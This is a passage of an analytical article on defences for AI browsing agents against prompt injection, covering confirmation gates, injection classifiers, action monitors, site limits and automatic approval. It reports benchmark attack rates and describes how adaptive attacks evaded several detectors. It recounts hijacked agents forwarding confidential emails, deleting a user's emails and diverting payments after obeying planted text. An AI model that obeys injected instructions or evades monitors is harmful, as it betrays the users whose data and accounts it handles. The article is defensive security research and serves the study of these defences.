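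1. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. Anything derived from untrusted data also becomes untrusted. If the agent combines the user's request with a stranger's email, the result is untrusted.
3. The software hides untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planner sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool or to a second, isolated model that reads the text and answers questions about it.
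4. If the planner has to read the text itself, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
5. Before a consequential action, the software checks whether the decision came from trusted data. For some actions that send data, it can instead check that every recipient may read the data. If the action passes, it runs without a request. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

This is a code-triggered gate, and an earlier system, FIDES, worked in much the same way. Prudentia's main addition is that the planner knows the rules and tries to find a route that doesn't require approval.

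A browsing agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. This replaces ten requests with one, but if the user misses a malicious instruction in the email, the agent can act on that too.

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures. Let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that fail the check and so need a person, and n the number of tasks. Then

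human-in-the-loop load = Σ vᵢ, summed over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR is the task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking the user at all. They tested four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The table gives the load for three of the models, with TCR@0 in brackets.

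| Agent | o3-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 (24.3%) | 52.0 (35.1%) | 59.4 (28.0%) |
| Adds labels and checks | 32.4 (35.5%) | 40.4 (43.4%) | 39.4 (38.4%) |
| FIDES | 18.8 (50.1%) | 41.3 (57.1%) | 7.8 (50.3%) |
| Prudentia | 16.4 (59.1%) | 7.3 (72.7%) | 23.8 (42.5%) |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asked. It also completed more tasks when approvals were unlimited, 80.0 per cent compared with 72.3. GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, was an exception. With that model, Prudentia asked for approval more often than FIDES and completed fewer tasks than the agent that always asked, 61.4 per cent compared with 72.2. The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can also lower it by failing. This partly explains the very low load for FIDES with GPT-4o, where it completed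 only 56.3 per cent of tasks.

The second benchmark, WASP, is closer to ordinary browsing. It has 84 test cases on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The user wants to comment on or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in the site's content. The basic agent strayed from the user's task in 15 to 29 per cent of cases on GitLab and 36 to 61 per cent on Reddit, depending on the model. It would have needed between one and about four approvals per task, because most clicks and typing counted as consequential. Prudentia never followed an injection or needed approval, and it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model.

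The perfect score follows from the design and the choice of tasks. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so the planner never had to see the injected text. The researchers also labelled everything users wrote as untrusted and the site's own buttons as trusted. On a page built by an attacker, the buttons would be untrusted too. Many ordinary tasks, such as answering an email or choosing a product from its reviews, depend on what the untrusted text says. For these, the agent would have to either ask again or leave the reading to the isolated model.

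Kolluri and colleagues assume that users will stop every injected action the agent asks them to confirm. They did not test this with people, and they leave the design of the requests to future work. The volunteers approved 55 per cent of harmful requests when they saw only a short description. If users did the same, more than half of the injected actions that reached them would still run.

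## Combining confirmations with classifiers, monitors and site limits

Even if users approve many of the harmful requests they see, a developer can still protect them by reducing how many they see. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all combine confirmation gates with other safeguards, which act at different times and use different information.

### Where each layer acts

In Anthropic's example, the user asks the agent only for drafts, but a planted email tells it to forward confidential messages. The table shows what each kind of safeguard could do about that email.

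| Layer | When it acts | Possible effect on the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before release | The model ignores the hidden text |
| Site limits | Before the agent opens or types into a site | None on the forwarding, which happens in the user's own mailbox |
| Injection classifier | When the email arrives on the screen | It flags the hidden text and pauses the agent |
| Action check | After the model proposes to forward the messages | It rejects the step, because the user asked for drafts |
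| Confirmation gate | Just before the messages go out | The user sees the outside address and refuses |
| Review | Afterwards | The user finds the forwarded messages in a log |

Site limits would matter if the injection told the agent to paste the messages into another website. The action check is easy in this example because sending an email isn't part of the user's task. If the user had asked the agent to answer the emails, sending would fit the task, and the check would have to detect the wrong address.

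Some layers also burden the user more than others. Training doesn't interrupt the user, but a developer needs time to retrain a model when a new attack appears. A classifier examines every page, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. Review can't recover the forwarded messages, but it can alert the developer to an attack that other users haven't yet encountered.

### Operator's layers

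OpenAI's Operator is an early case in which the developer published figures for several layers of defence. OpenAI tested how well the model itself resisted injection in 31 scenarios, all of which had fooled some earlier version. With no safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62 per cent of them. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47 per cent, and the final model was susceptible in 23 per cent, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these seven by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

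The 23 per cent figure doesn't measure how often injections in general would work. It may be too high for that, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already succeeded against its models, or too low, because OpenAI could have improved the final model with those same attacks in mind.

OpenAI added a classifier, which it calls a monitor, that pauses Operator when the screen appears to contain an injection. On 77 attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers attack the system, the monitor had 99 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. It missed one borderline attempt, which failed against Operator anyway. It also detected the concerning one of the 31 scenarios.

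On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, a rate of about 0.34 per cent. That sounds negligible, but an agent looks at many screens during a task. If false alarms are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a 50-screen task is

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.15

so the monitor would interrupt about 15 per cent of such tasks for no reason. In practice, a page with suspicious-looking text would probably trigger it on several screens in a row. Fewer tasks would then have false alarms, but those tasks would have more of them.

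The monitor's precision would also be far below 90 per cent in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer than in the test. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every correct one.

The monitor's main advantage over training is that OpenAI can update it quickly. After one red-teaming session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. The 79 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how well the monitor detects attacks OpenAI has not seen before.

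Watch mode enforces supervision on sensitive sites. If the user leaves the page or shows no activity, Operator pauses, and the user can restart the task once they are back. Because the pause depends on the user's behaviour, text on a page has no obvious way to prevent it. But activity only shows that someone is there. A person who occasionally moves the mouse while talking on the phone can keep the task running and may still miss the agent forwarding emails.

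### Chrome's layers

Google launched Chrome's agent, auto browse, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Its security design, which Parker had described the month before, relies heavily on components that never read the web page.

1. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It puts each one in a read-only set, from which the agent may take information, or a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type. Web content does not reach this function.
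2. Chrome shows the page to the planner, the model that chooses the next step. It leaves out frames from origins outside the two sets, so an unrelated advertisement on a shop's page can't inject anything.
3. While the planner works, an injection classifier examines the same page. If it finds content that deliberately targets the model, Chrome does not carry out actions based on that content.
4. The planner proposes an action. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's goal. If it does not, the critic vetoes it and gives the planner feedback for a new attempt. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.
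5. If the action would open an origin outside the sets, a variant of the critic first decides whether that origin is relevant.
6. If the action is on Google's list of sensitive steps, the agent asks the user for confirmation or hands over the step.

The agent also writes each step to a work log, and the user can pause or stop it at any time.

The critic resembles the second model that Shapira and colleagues suggested. An attacker can't address the critic directly but can still influence what the planner proposes. If an attacker diverted the payment for a builder's invoice, for example, the critic would probably approve it because it matches the user's request.

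The origin sets limit the damage from a planner that has accepted an injection. The planner can read only from origins in the sets and send data only to those it may write to, so it can't read the user's bank page during a shopping task. The sets help less with webmail, because the agent needs to both read and write there and can forward an email without leaving the site. The critic or the confirmation would have to stop the forwarding.

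Google first released a partial version of this design, which tracked only the read-writable set, while the company worked out how much friction the limits would cause. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other sites.

The confirmations use both kinds of trigger. Software checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens one. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Berschadski (2026) makes a stronger claim to business customers in *Future Mode Part 2*, saying that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Google's help page for users is closer to Parker's wording, which is safer to rely on.

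Google tests the whole system with software that generates malicious websites, beginning with attacks written by security researchers. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, for example through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could cause lasting harm. Engineers use the attack success rate to check whether a change makes the agent less safe. Neither Parker nor Berschadski publishes those rates, so outsiders can assess the design but not how much protection each layer adds.

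### Edge's layers

Microsoft's browser has similar layers but leaves more decisions to the user. The company's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the first preview of the browser's agent. By default, the agent could work on a curated list of sites and needed the user's approval for any other. SmartScreen, the browser's existing protection against scams and malware, blocked known malicious sites, and the agent couldn't click past the block. A service called Prompt Shields analysed page data for attacks.

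*Browse with Copilot*, Microsoft's help page for the product that grew out of the preview, describes three settings. Light lets the agent work on most sites without permission, Balanced requires permission for unfamiliar sites, and Strict requires it for every site. When prompted, the user can allow the site once, allow it always or cancel. The agent also asks for the user's attention before actions such as buying an item or sending an email.

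Chrome and Edge differ most when the agent seems to have strayed from its task. Chrome's critic vetoes the action, while Edge asks the user whether to continue if a second model detects possible drift. In Microsoft's example, Edge displays a warning that a Wikipedia page might be unrelated to the task, with options to continue or cancel. Asking lets the user continue after a false alarm, which a Wikipedia page could easily cause. But if the agent has followed an injection, the user has to recognise that from little more than the site's name.

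Microsoft also removed some of the agent's abilities altogether. In the preview, the agent could not download or select files, access browser settings, launch other applications, or use saved passwords and form data. These limits don't depend on detecting an attack. The agent can still do a lot, however, because it uses the browser's cookies. If the user is signed in to a shop, the agent is signed in too and doesn't need the password.

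Businesses can impose tighter limits. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a version of the agent that runs only on sites an employer's IT department has chosen. The employer's rules on sensitive data, such as a ban on copying it, still apply while the agent works. Berschadski describes a similar arrangement for Chrome, in which an agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. Employees can't override these rules by approving a harmful request out of habit.

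Chrome's history marks pages that the agent opened in the background, and Edge saves the agent's screenshots with the conversation for up to 30 days. These records help users who already suspect something, but few others are likely to look through old screenshots. Developers can respond faster once a threat is found. Microsoft says SmartScreen can block a newly confirmed scam site for all Edge users within minutes and can stop the agent reading an unsafe site within hours.

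### Blocking outright or letting the user override

When a classifier flags a page, the software can block the agent without consulting the user, or ask the user whether to continue. Two research systems illustrate the choice.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that blocks pages outright. It reads the raw text of a page before the agent does, and splits long pages into pieces that it can check in parallel. If it flags any piece, the software replaces the whole page with a notice that it blocked content. The notice leaves out the details of the attack so that the agent can't act on them while telling the user what happened.

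In tests on 3,680 pages, BrowseSafe had a recall of 84.1 per cent and a precision of 97.8 per cent, and took less than a second. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.904, compared with 0.863 for the best general-purpose model in the study. The test was fairly demanding because harmless pages also contained hidden fields and other features that resemble attacks.

The score fell to 0.788 when the researchers tested the classifier on ways of placing an injection in a page that they had left out of its training. The score was higher on new websites and new kinds of attack. BrowseSafe reads only text, so it can't detect an instruction inside an image.

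The researchers set the classifier's threshold at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, and note that accepting 5 or 10 per cent would catch many more attacks. Even at 1 per cent, a task that covers 50 pages has about a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one harmless page, if false alarms are independent. The user can't recover a lost page, which is the main argument for allowing an override.

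*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs a guard model alongside the agent. While the agent is deciding what to do, the guard examines the screenshot, the page text and the user's instruction. An action runs if the guard approves it, or if the human authorises it after the guard refuses. Otherwise the task ends.

The larger of the two guards had a recall of 98.4 per cent on pages like those in its training data, and between 87.6 and 93.7 per cent on three sets of attacks from other researchers. It took about three seconds per step, less than the agents needed to choose an action, so it did not slow them down.

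Chen and colleagues then attached the guard to two agents built on older models and attacked them on copies of three websites. Attacks on the agent based on Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time without a defence and never with the larger guard. For the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate fell from between 17 and 37 per cent to at most 1.7 per cent. They describe no human approver in these tests, so the results presumably show what happens when the guard's refusal is final.

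They did simulate a user when measuring the guard's effect on harmless tasks. The guard made the agents somewhat less successful, mainly at shopping, but letting the user confirm once that a flagged page was safe recovered some of this loss. Every page in that test was safe, so the experiments measured how much usefulness an override restores, but not how many attacks it lets through.

A worked example suggests that the downside could be large. Suppose an agent has been hijacked, meaning that an injection has led it to attempt the attacker's action, and it proposes 100 harmful actions. The classifier catches 90 of them, and users approve 30 per cent of the harmful requests they see.

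| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks, and nobody asks the user | 10 |
| The classifier flags, and the user may override it | 37 |
| The user decides on every action, with no classifier | 30 |
| The classifier blocks, and the user decides on the rest | 3 |

With an override, the ten actions the classifier misses run without the user being asked, and 27 of the 90 it catches run because the user approves them. This is worse than having no classifier and asking the user every time, because an attack needs to get past only the classifier or the user. If the classifier's blocks are final and the user must confirm every remaining action, an attack has to get past both.

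The comparison is a little unfair to overrides, since people may take more care over a warning that appears only when something looks wrong. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked through malware and phishing warnings at rates as low as about 10 per cent. If users approved flagged actions at that rate, 19 of the 100 would run. But users would not trust an injection classifier that raises 34 false alarms for every real one as much as they trusted those warnings. A developer could compromise by letting users override a block on reading a page, while still requiring confirmation for any consequential action that follows.

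### Multiplying the layers

A simple formula gives an idea of how much a confirmation gate adds to the layers before it. Let h be the chance that an injection hijacks the agent, m the chance that the monitor catches a hijacked action and blocks it, g the chance that the gate appears for an action the monitor missed, and a the chance that the user approves the request. Then

P(harm) = h(1 − m)[(1 − g) + ga]

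The attack has to hijack the agent and get past the monitor. It then succeeds if no confirmation gate appears, or if one appears and the user approves the action.

If h = 0.10, m = 0.90, g = 0.92 and a = 0.30, the first two factors give 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so 1 per cent of attacks would cause harm without a gate. The bracketed term is 0.08 + 0.276 = 0.356, so the gate stops nearly two-thirds of the attacks that reach it and lowers the overall rate to about 0.36 per cent.

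These values are assumptions, and some are generous. For example, the 0.92 is Operator's recall in a test where nobody was attacking it. The next table changes one value at a time, and then three together.

| Assumption changed | Attacks that cause harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36% |
| Users approve 55% of harmful requests | 0.59% |
| The gate appears in only half of attacks | 0.65% |
| The monitor catches 79% of hijacked actions | 0.75% |
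| All three of these changes | 1.63% |

Even if users never approved a harmful request, 0.08 per cent of attacks would still succeed, because the gate sometimes fails to appear. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent would help more, cutting the overall success rate to about 0.04 per cent. Improving the monitor therefore looks like the best option, as long as it keeps that catch rate against attackers who know about it.

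A more basic problem with the formula is that developers usually measure each layer separately, on whatever attacks they have. The formula is correct if each value describes the attacks that got past the earlier layers. Multiplying separately measured values assumes that an attack that defeats one layer is no more likely than any other to defeat the next.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 injections hijack the agent. Ninety of these attacks are crude, and the monitor catches them all. The other ten present the harmful action as part of the user's task, and the monitor misses them. The model that triggers the gate also classifies eight of the ten as routine steps, so no confirmation request appears. The user sees requests for the last two and approves both because they fit the task. All ten attacks succeed, so 1 per cent of the 1,000 injections cause harm, the same as without the gate.

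Separate tests on the same 100 attacks could still have produced the reassuring figures. The monitor would have caught 90. If the gate had appeared for every crude attack, it would have appeared for 92 attacks in total, and users could have approved about 30 per cent of those requests by also approving some of the crude ones. These figures are compatible with anything from 0 to 1 per cent of attacks causing harm, depending on how the failures overlap.

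In the builder's invoice case, nearly every layer fails because the attacker changes only an account number. This adds no instruction to the page, so neither a classifier that looks for instructions nor a model trained to ignore them stops the attack. The payment serves the user's goal, so it passes the action check. The confirmation is accurate, and the user is expecting it. A fifth layer that also checked whether the payment fitted the task would not help, but a list of account numbers the user had paid before could.

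### Defences against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who knows how a defence works will look for attacks it misses, so the defence's recall on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using AdaptiveVPI, their benchmark of 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, and the screenshot does not show the address behind the pop-up's button.

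Half of the pages are for agents that work from screenshots alone, and half are for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers first tested each defence on fixed pages. They then had a language model revise the pop-ups, giving it a description of the defence and feedback from up to ten attempts per page. The model had no access to the defence's code or weights.

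They counted how often the agent reached the attacker's page, how often it interacted with it, and how often it was compromised. The agent counted as compromised if it requested a file, typed something into a sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence stopped it. This measure doesn't require a completed download or a real password, so it somewhat overstates the damage.

The study covered 11 defences, ten of which also worked for screenshot agents. Most are detectors, such as WARD and SnapGuard, that look for injections in the page. DeAction instead compares each proposed action with the user's task. The rest, including In-Context Defense, add warnings or worked examples to the agent's instructions. The table gives compromise rates for four of the 11 defences.

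| Defence | Agent with page elements, fixed attack | Agent with page elements, adapted attack | Screenshot agent, fixed attack | Screenshot agent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD (larger version) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

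Adapted attacks compromised about 92 per cent of runs with either kind of agent, averaged over all the defences. Adaptation removed most of the benefit of defences that had worked well against the fixed pages. SnapGuard's good early result was partly luck, because it was reacting more to plain borders in the screenshots than to the attack.

WARD failed against the new pop-ups even before the attacker adapted. It had stopped every attack that the researchers counted as a compromise on an older benchmark, where the pop-ups stated the malicious request openly. It apparently recognised suspicious wording, which the new pop-ups lacked. OpenAI has observed that real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which suggests that the new pop-ups are the more realistic test.

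The researchers also retrained WARD on their own attack pages. This cut compromises on the fixed pages to zero, but the detector then flagged 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 77 per cent for other agents, up from about 1 per cent. At those rates users would stop using the agent or override nearly every warning. DeAction had a similar problem, raising alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agents that receive page elements.

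Changing the agent's model gave little protection. The attacker developed its pages against a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The pages that compromised it were then tried unchanged on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with the same defences in place, and succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average. If the agent, its monitor and its action check are all language models with similar training, they may also fail on the same attacks, which is a further reason not to multiply their separate success rates.

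All three agents used small open-weight models, which followed the attacks about nine times in ten with no defence. The leading commercial models resist injection much better, so the 92 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often an attack on Chrome or ChatGPT would succeed. The fall in protection between fixed and adapted attacks is more useful, because a commercial developer's classifier could also protect less well against adapted attacks.

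The benchmark did not include confirmation gates or site limits, which might have stopped some of the attacks. A pop-up can hide its destination from a screenshot, but the browser needs the address to open the page. Chrome's origin check would test whether that address was relevant to the task, and a faithful confirmation could show it to the user. Edge's preview, which had downloads disabled, would have blocked the files that a third of the test pages tried to deliver. These controls do not depend on the pop-up's wording, so rewording it would not affect them, but an attacker could host the next page on a site that the agent is allowed to use.

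## Attack rates without confirmations, and the move to automatic approval

As developers improve their models and classifiers, users have fewer injected actions to refuse. Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use since August 2025, and the rate with safeguards on has fallen from 11.2 per cent to almost zero. Anthropic doesn't describe a user who could refuse an action in any of these tests, so the rates roughly measure how many attacks would reach a confirmation gate, not how many the gate would stop. Anthropic has also made automatic approval the default in its newer side panel, which gives users fewer chances to refuse.

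### The first results

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial of the Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. In one successful attack, the agent followed instructions in a planted email and deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

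Anthropic then improved the agent's standing instructions, blocked some high-risk types of site, such as financial services, and began testing classifiers. With the new safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2 per cent. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7 per cent to zero. Anthropic had worked on defences specifically against these four types, so the second result is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop other attacks.

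All these tests used an experimental "autonomous mode", which let the agent act without the user's approval but kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions. By default, the extension asked for approval before high-risk actions. The attack rate under the default settings would therefore have been lower than 11.2 per cent if users had refused some of the harmful actions.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and could hardly imagine a good case for releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that the default settings kept people more involved, but did not think it reasonable to expect users to make good decisions about these risks.

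The studies of how people handle approval requests mostly support him on this. If he is right, confirmations could not have made up for an 11.2 per cent failure rate. But his doubt about users is also a reason to prefer an automated check to a confirmation, if developers are going to release these agents anyway.

### A stronger attacker in November

By November 2025 Anthropic was using an attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic calculated the success rate only from attacks the model encountered.

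| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards had halved the success rate in August, but they did much less against this attacker. For Opus 4.5, the difference between 8.0 and 7.6 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. A safeguard's measured benefit evidently depends heavily on which attacks the developer tests it against.

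Better safeguards also helped more than a better model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 without any. Anthropic wrote that a 1 per cent attack success rate was still a meaningful risk, but the results informed its decision to offer the extension to everyone on its Max plan. It extended access to its other paid plans in December, according to the updated post, *Piloting Claude in Chrome*.

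### Two figures for Claude Opus 4.8

The rates Anthropic published in May 2026 look alarming beside November's. VentureBeat (2026) reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged and 0.5 per cent afterwards. These figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. On its safety page for the extension, Anthropic claims a rate below 0.08 per cent for the same model.

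The rate rose to 31.5 per cent on a harder test, so the rise does not mean that the model had become easier to fool. Anthropic explains that the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 had fallen to nearly zero on the earlier test, so professional red-teamers looked for new attacks in more complex web environments. Anthropic chose 129 environments that it had kept out of training and made ten attempts in each. It counted an attack only if the model saw the injected text, and software in the environment checked whether the attack had worked.

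For the browser test, red-teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used the same attacks on Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's description of the attacker as adapting in real time is therefore misleading for this test. An attacker working directly against Opus 4.8 might have succeeded more often.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the 0.08 per cent figure. The table combines both cards' results for Opus 4.8 with thinking, Anthropic's term for a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

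| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 62.8% (81 of 129) |
| Those deployed in May 2026 | 0.5% | 3.9% (5 of 129) |
| Auto mode, tested in July 2026 | 0.08% | 0.8% (1 of 129) |

Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios makes 1,290 attempts, so one success is a rate of 0.078 per cent. This is probably the source of the safety page's "less than 0.08%", although that page describes its test only as internal and based on known effective techniques.

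The difference between 0.5 and 0.08 per cent therefore seems to come from the safeguards. In May, Anthropic's standard protection in most of its agentic products was a set of probes, small detectors that use the model's internal activity to spot injected instructions. Auto mode adds a classifier that examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. But the improvement is a drop from about six successful attempts to one. With thinking turned off, successes rose from none in May to one in July. These numbers are too small to show how much the action classifier added.

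The scenario column shows that the successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 scenarios (63 per cent), and about half of the attempts in those scenarios worked. All ten attempts failed in the other 48. If every attempt had had an independent 31.5 per cent chance of success, about 98 per cent of scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

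### Zero successes against Opus 5

Opus 5 resisted these attacks much better than Opus 4.8 without any safeguards, and with auto mode no attack succeeded.

| Model (with thinking) | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is too strong. Without auto mode, at least one attack worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, none worked, but if these scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be compatible with up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios being vulnerable, at 95 per cent confidence. Real attackers would also look for scenarios that work rather than choose at random.

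Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers fail independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That is a reasonable aim, but readers can't check it because the card does not give browser results for each layer alone. The benefit of the probes also varies between settings, and when Opus 4.8 controlled a whole desktop, the probes cut the attack rate only from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent.

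Published results do not allow a fair comparison of different developers' browsing products. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, while Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3. In a separate benchmark covering coding, tool use and computer use, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped build that benchmark, and it includes no confirmation gates.

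### What the confirmation itself adds

Anthropic compares an agent with safeguards to the same agent without them. To measure how much the gate itself contributes, researchers would need to run the same attacks with and without confirmations, with real people deciding whether to approve. They would also need to record how often the gate appeared after an attack got past the other defences, and how often people then refused.

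Until someone does this, the contribution can only be estimated. Let r be the share of attacks that get past the model and its automated safeguards, g the chance that a gate then appears, and a the chance that the user approves. The gate prevents

r × g × (1 − a)

of all attacks. The next table uses Anthropic's rates for r and generously assumes that the gate always appears. It takes a to be 55 per cent, the share of harmful actions that volunteers approved when they saw only a short description. The last column supposes that users receive 1,000 legitimate requests for every attack attempt.

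| Attack success rate before the gate | Successes per million attempts without a gate | Stopped by users | Harmful requests users would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 112,000 | 50,400 | 1 in about 8,900 |
| 1.4% | 14,000 | 6,300 | 1 in about 71,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,250 | 1 in about 200,000 |
| 0.08% | 800 | 360 | 1 in about 1.25 million |

The rates come from different tests, so the rows are not a trend, but they do show that a gate becomes less useful as the other safeguards improve. The gate stops 45 per cent of the remaining attacks in every row, but that is far fewer attacks when few remain, and users still have to answer the same number of legitimate requests. At 16.3 seconds per decision, users would spend about 40 hours reading requests for each harmful one they saw at the first row's attack rate, and about 5,700 hours at the last row's.

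The constant 45 per cent is probably too optimistic for the lower rows. Approval fatigue would be worse there, and the attacks that get past a good classifier may be the ones that best fit the user's task.

A gate remains much more valuable for an agent without these safeguards. According to VentureBeat, developers who use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API don't get the protections built into its browser products. If a developer built a browsing agent this way and added no safeguards of their own, Anthropic's test suggests that the attack success rate would be closer to 31.5 per cent than to 0.08 per cent. On the table's assumptions, confirmations would then stop about 142,000 of every million attempted attacks.

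### How automatic approval works

Users of Anthropic's extension choose one of three permission modes from a menu in the chat box. In "Manually approve", Claude first proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Anthropic says this mode asks before each action, but also says that Claude works independently within an approved plan and checks again before sensitive actions. A user who chooses manual approval may therefore review fewer actions than the name suggests.

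In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude keeps working while an automated check reviews each action before it runs. The check looks for risks such as data exfiltration and prompt injection, and has access to the latest screenshot. It allows actions it classifies as lower-risk. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or pauses to ask the user. After repeated blocks, the extension returns to asking for permission at every step.

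"Skip all approvals" removes both the pauses and the automated check of actions. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, which would rule out most work on the open web.

Some restrictions apply in every mode, including the bans on purchases and permanent deletions and the requirement for explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive data. It is unclear how that requirement fits with a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask. Automatic approval therefore matters most for actions these rules don't cover, such as sending an email or publishing a post.

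Anthropic runs the side panel as a session of Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, on its Max, Ultra and Team plans. It is extending this to Pro subscribers, and Enterprise customers get it once an administrator enables Cowork in the cloud. The panel starts in "Automatically approve", but Anthropic says that a change of mode carries over to future sessions. This helps users who switch to manual approval, but a user who skips all approvals for one trusted task will still be in that mode for the next task.

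### Where Atlas's agent went

OpenAI's and Google's stated rules both require more than an automated check for messages and payments. OpenAI no longer offers the agent in a separate browser. It launched that browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

OpenAI directs users to the desktop app for longer browsing tasks with an agent. The app supports multiple tabs, downloads and account logins. OpenAI also offers a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for help while browsing in Chrome.

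The closure of Atlas is poor evidence that OpenAI had given up on securing browsing agents. SC Media called Atlas "vulnerability-plagued" when it reported the closure, but OpenAI moved the agent's functions into other products, and TechRadar attributes the decision to a focus on a single app. Researchers would need to repeat their Atlas tests on the desktop app to find out which weaknesses remain.

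### The case for automatic approval

The main argument for automatic approval is that an automated check examines the thousandth action as thoroughly as the first, because it isn't affected by approval fatigue or haste. It can also review page visits and other routine steps, which are far too numerous to show a person.

By Anthropic's figures, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. The two automated layers together prevented more than 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, whereas the testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The tasks and attacks differed, but the gap is large enough that an automated check could be considerably worse in practice and still do better than those testers.

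Automatic approval should also leave users with fewer requests, a larger share of which deserve attention. However, Yan's participants were no better at judging unwanted actions when an automated reviewer had removed the harmless ones.

When auto mode flags an action and pauses to ask the user, the user can still approve it. Anthropic doesn't mention a user making this choice in its tests, so it presumably counted a pause as a successful defence when it reported a zero per cent attack success rate. If some users approved flagged actions, the real attack success rate would be higher, by an amount that depends on how often the check asks instead of blocking outright.

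### The case against it

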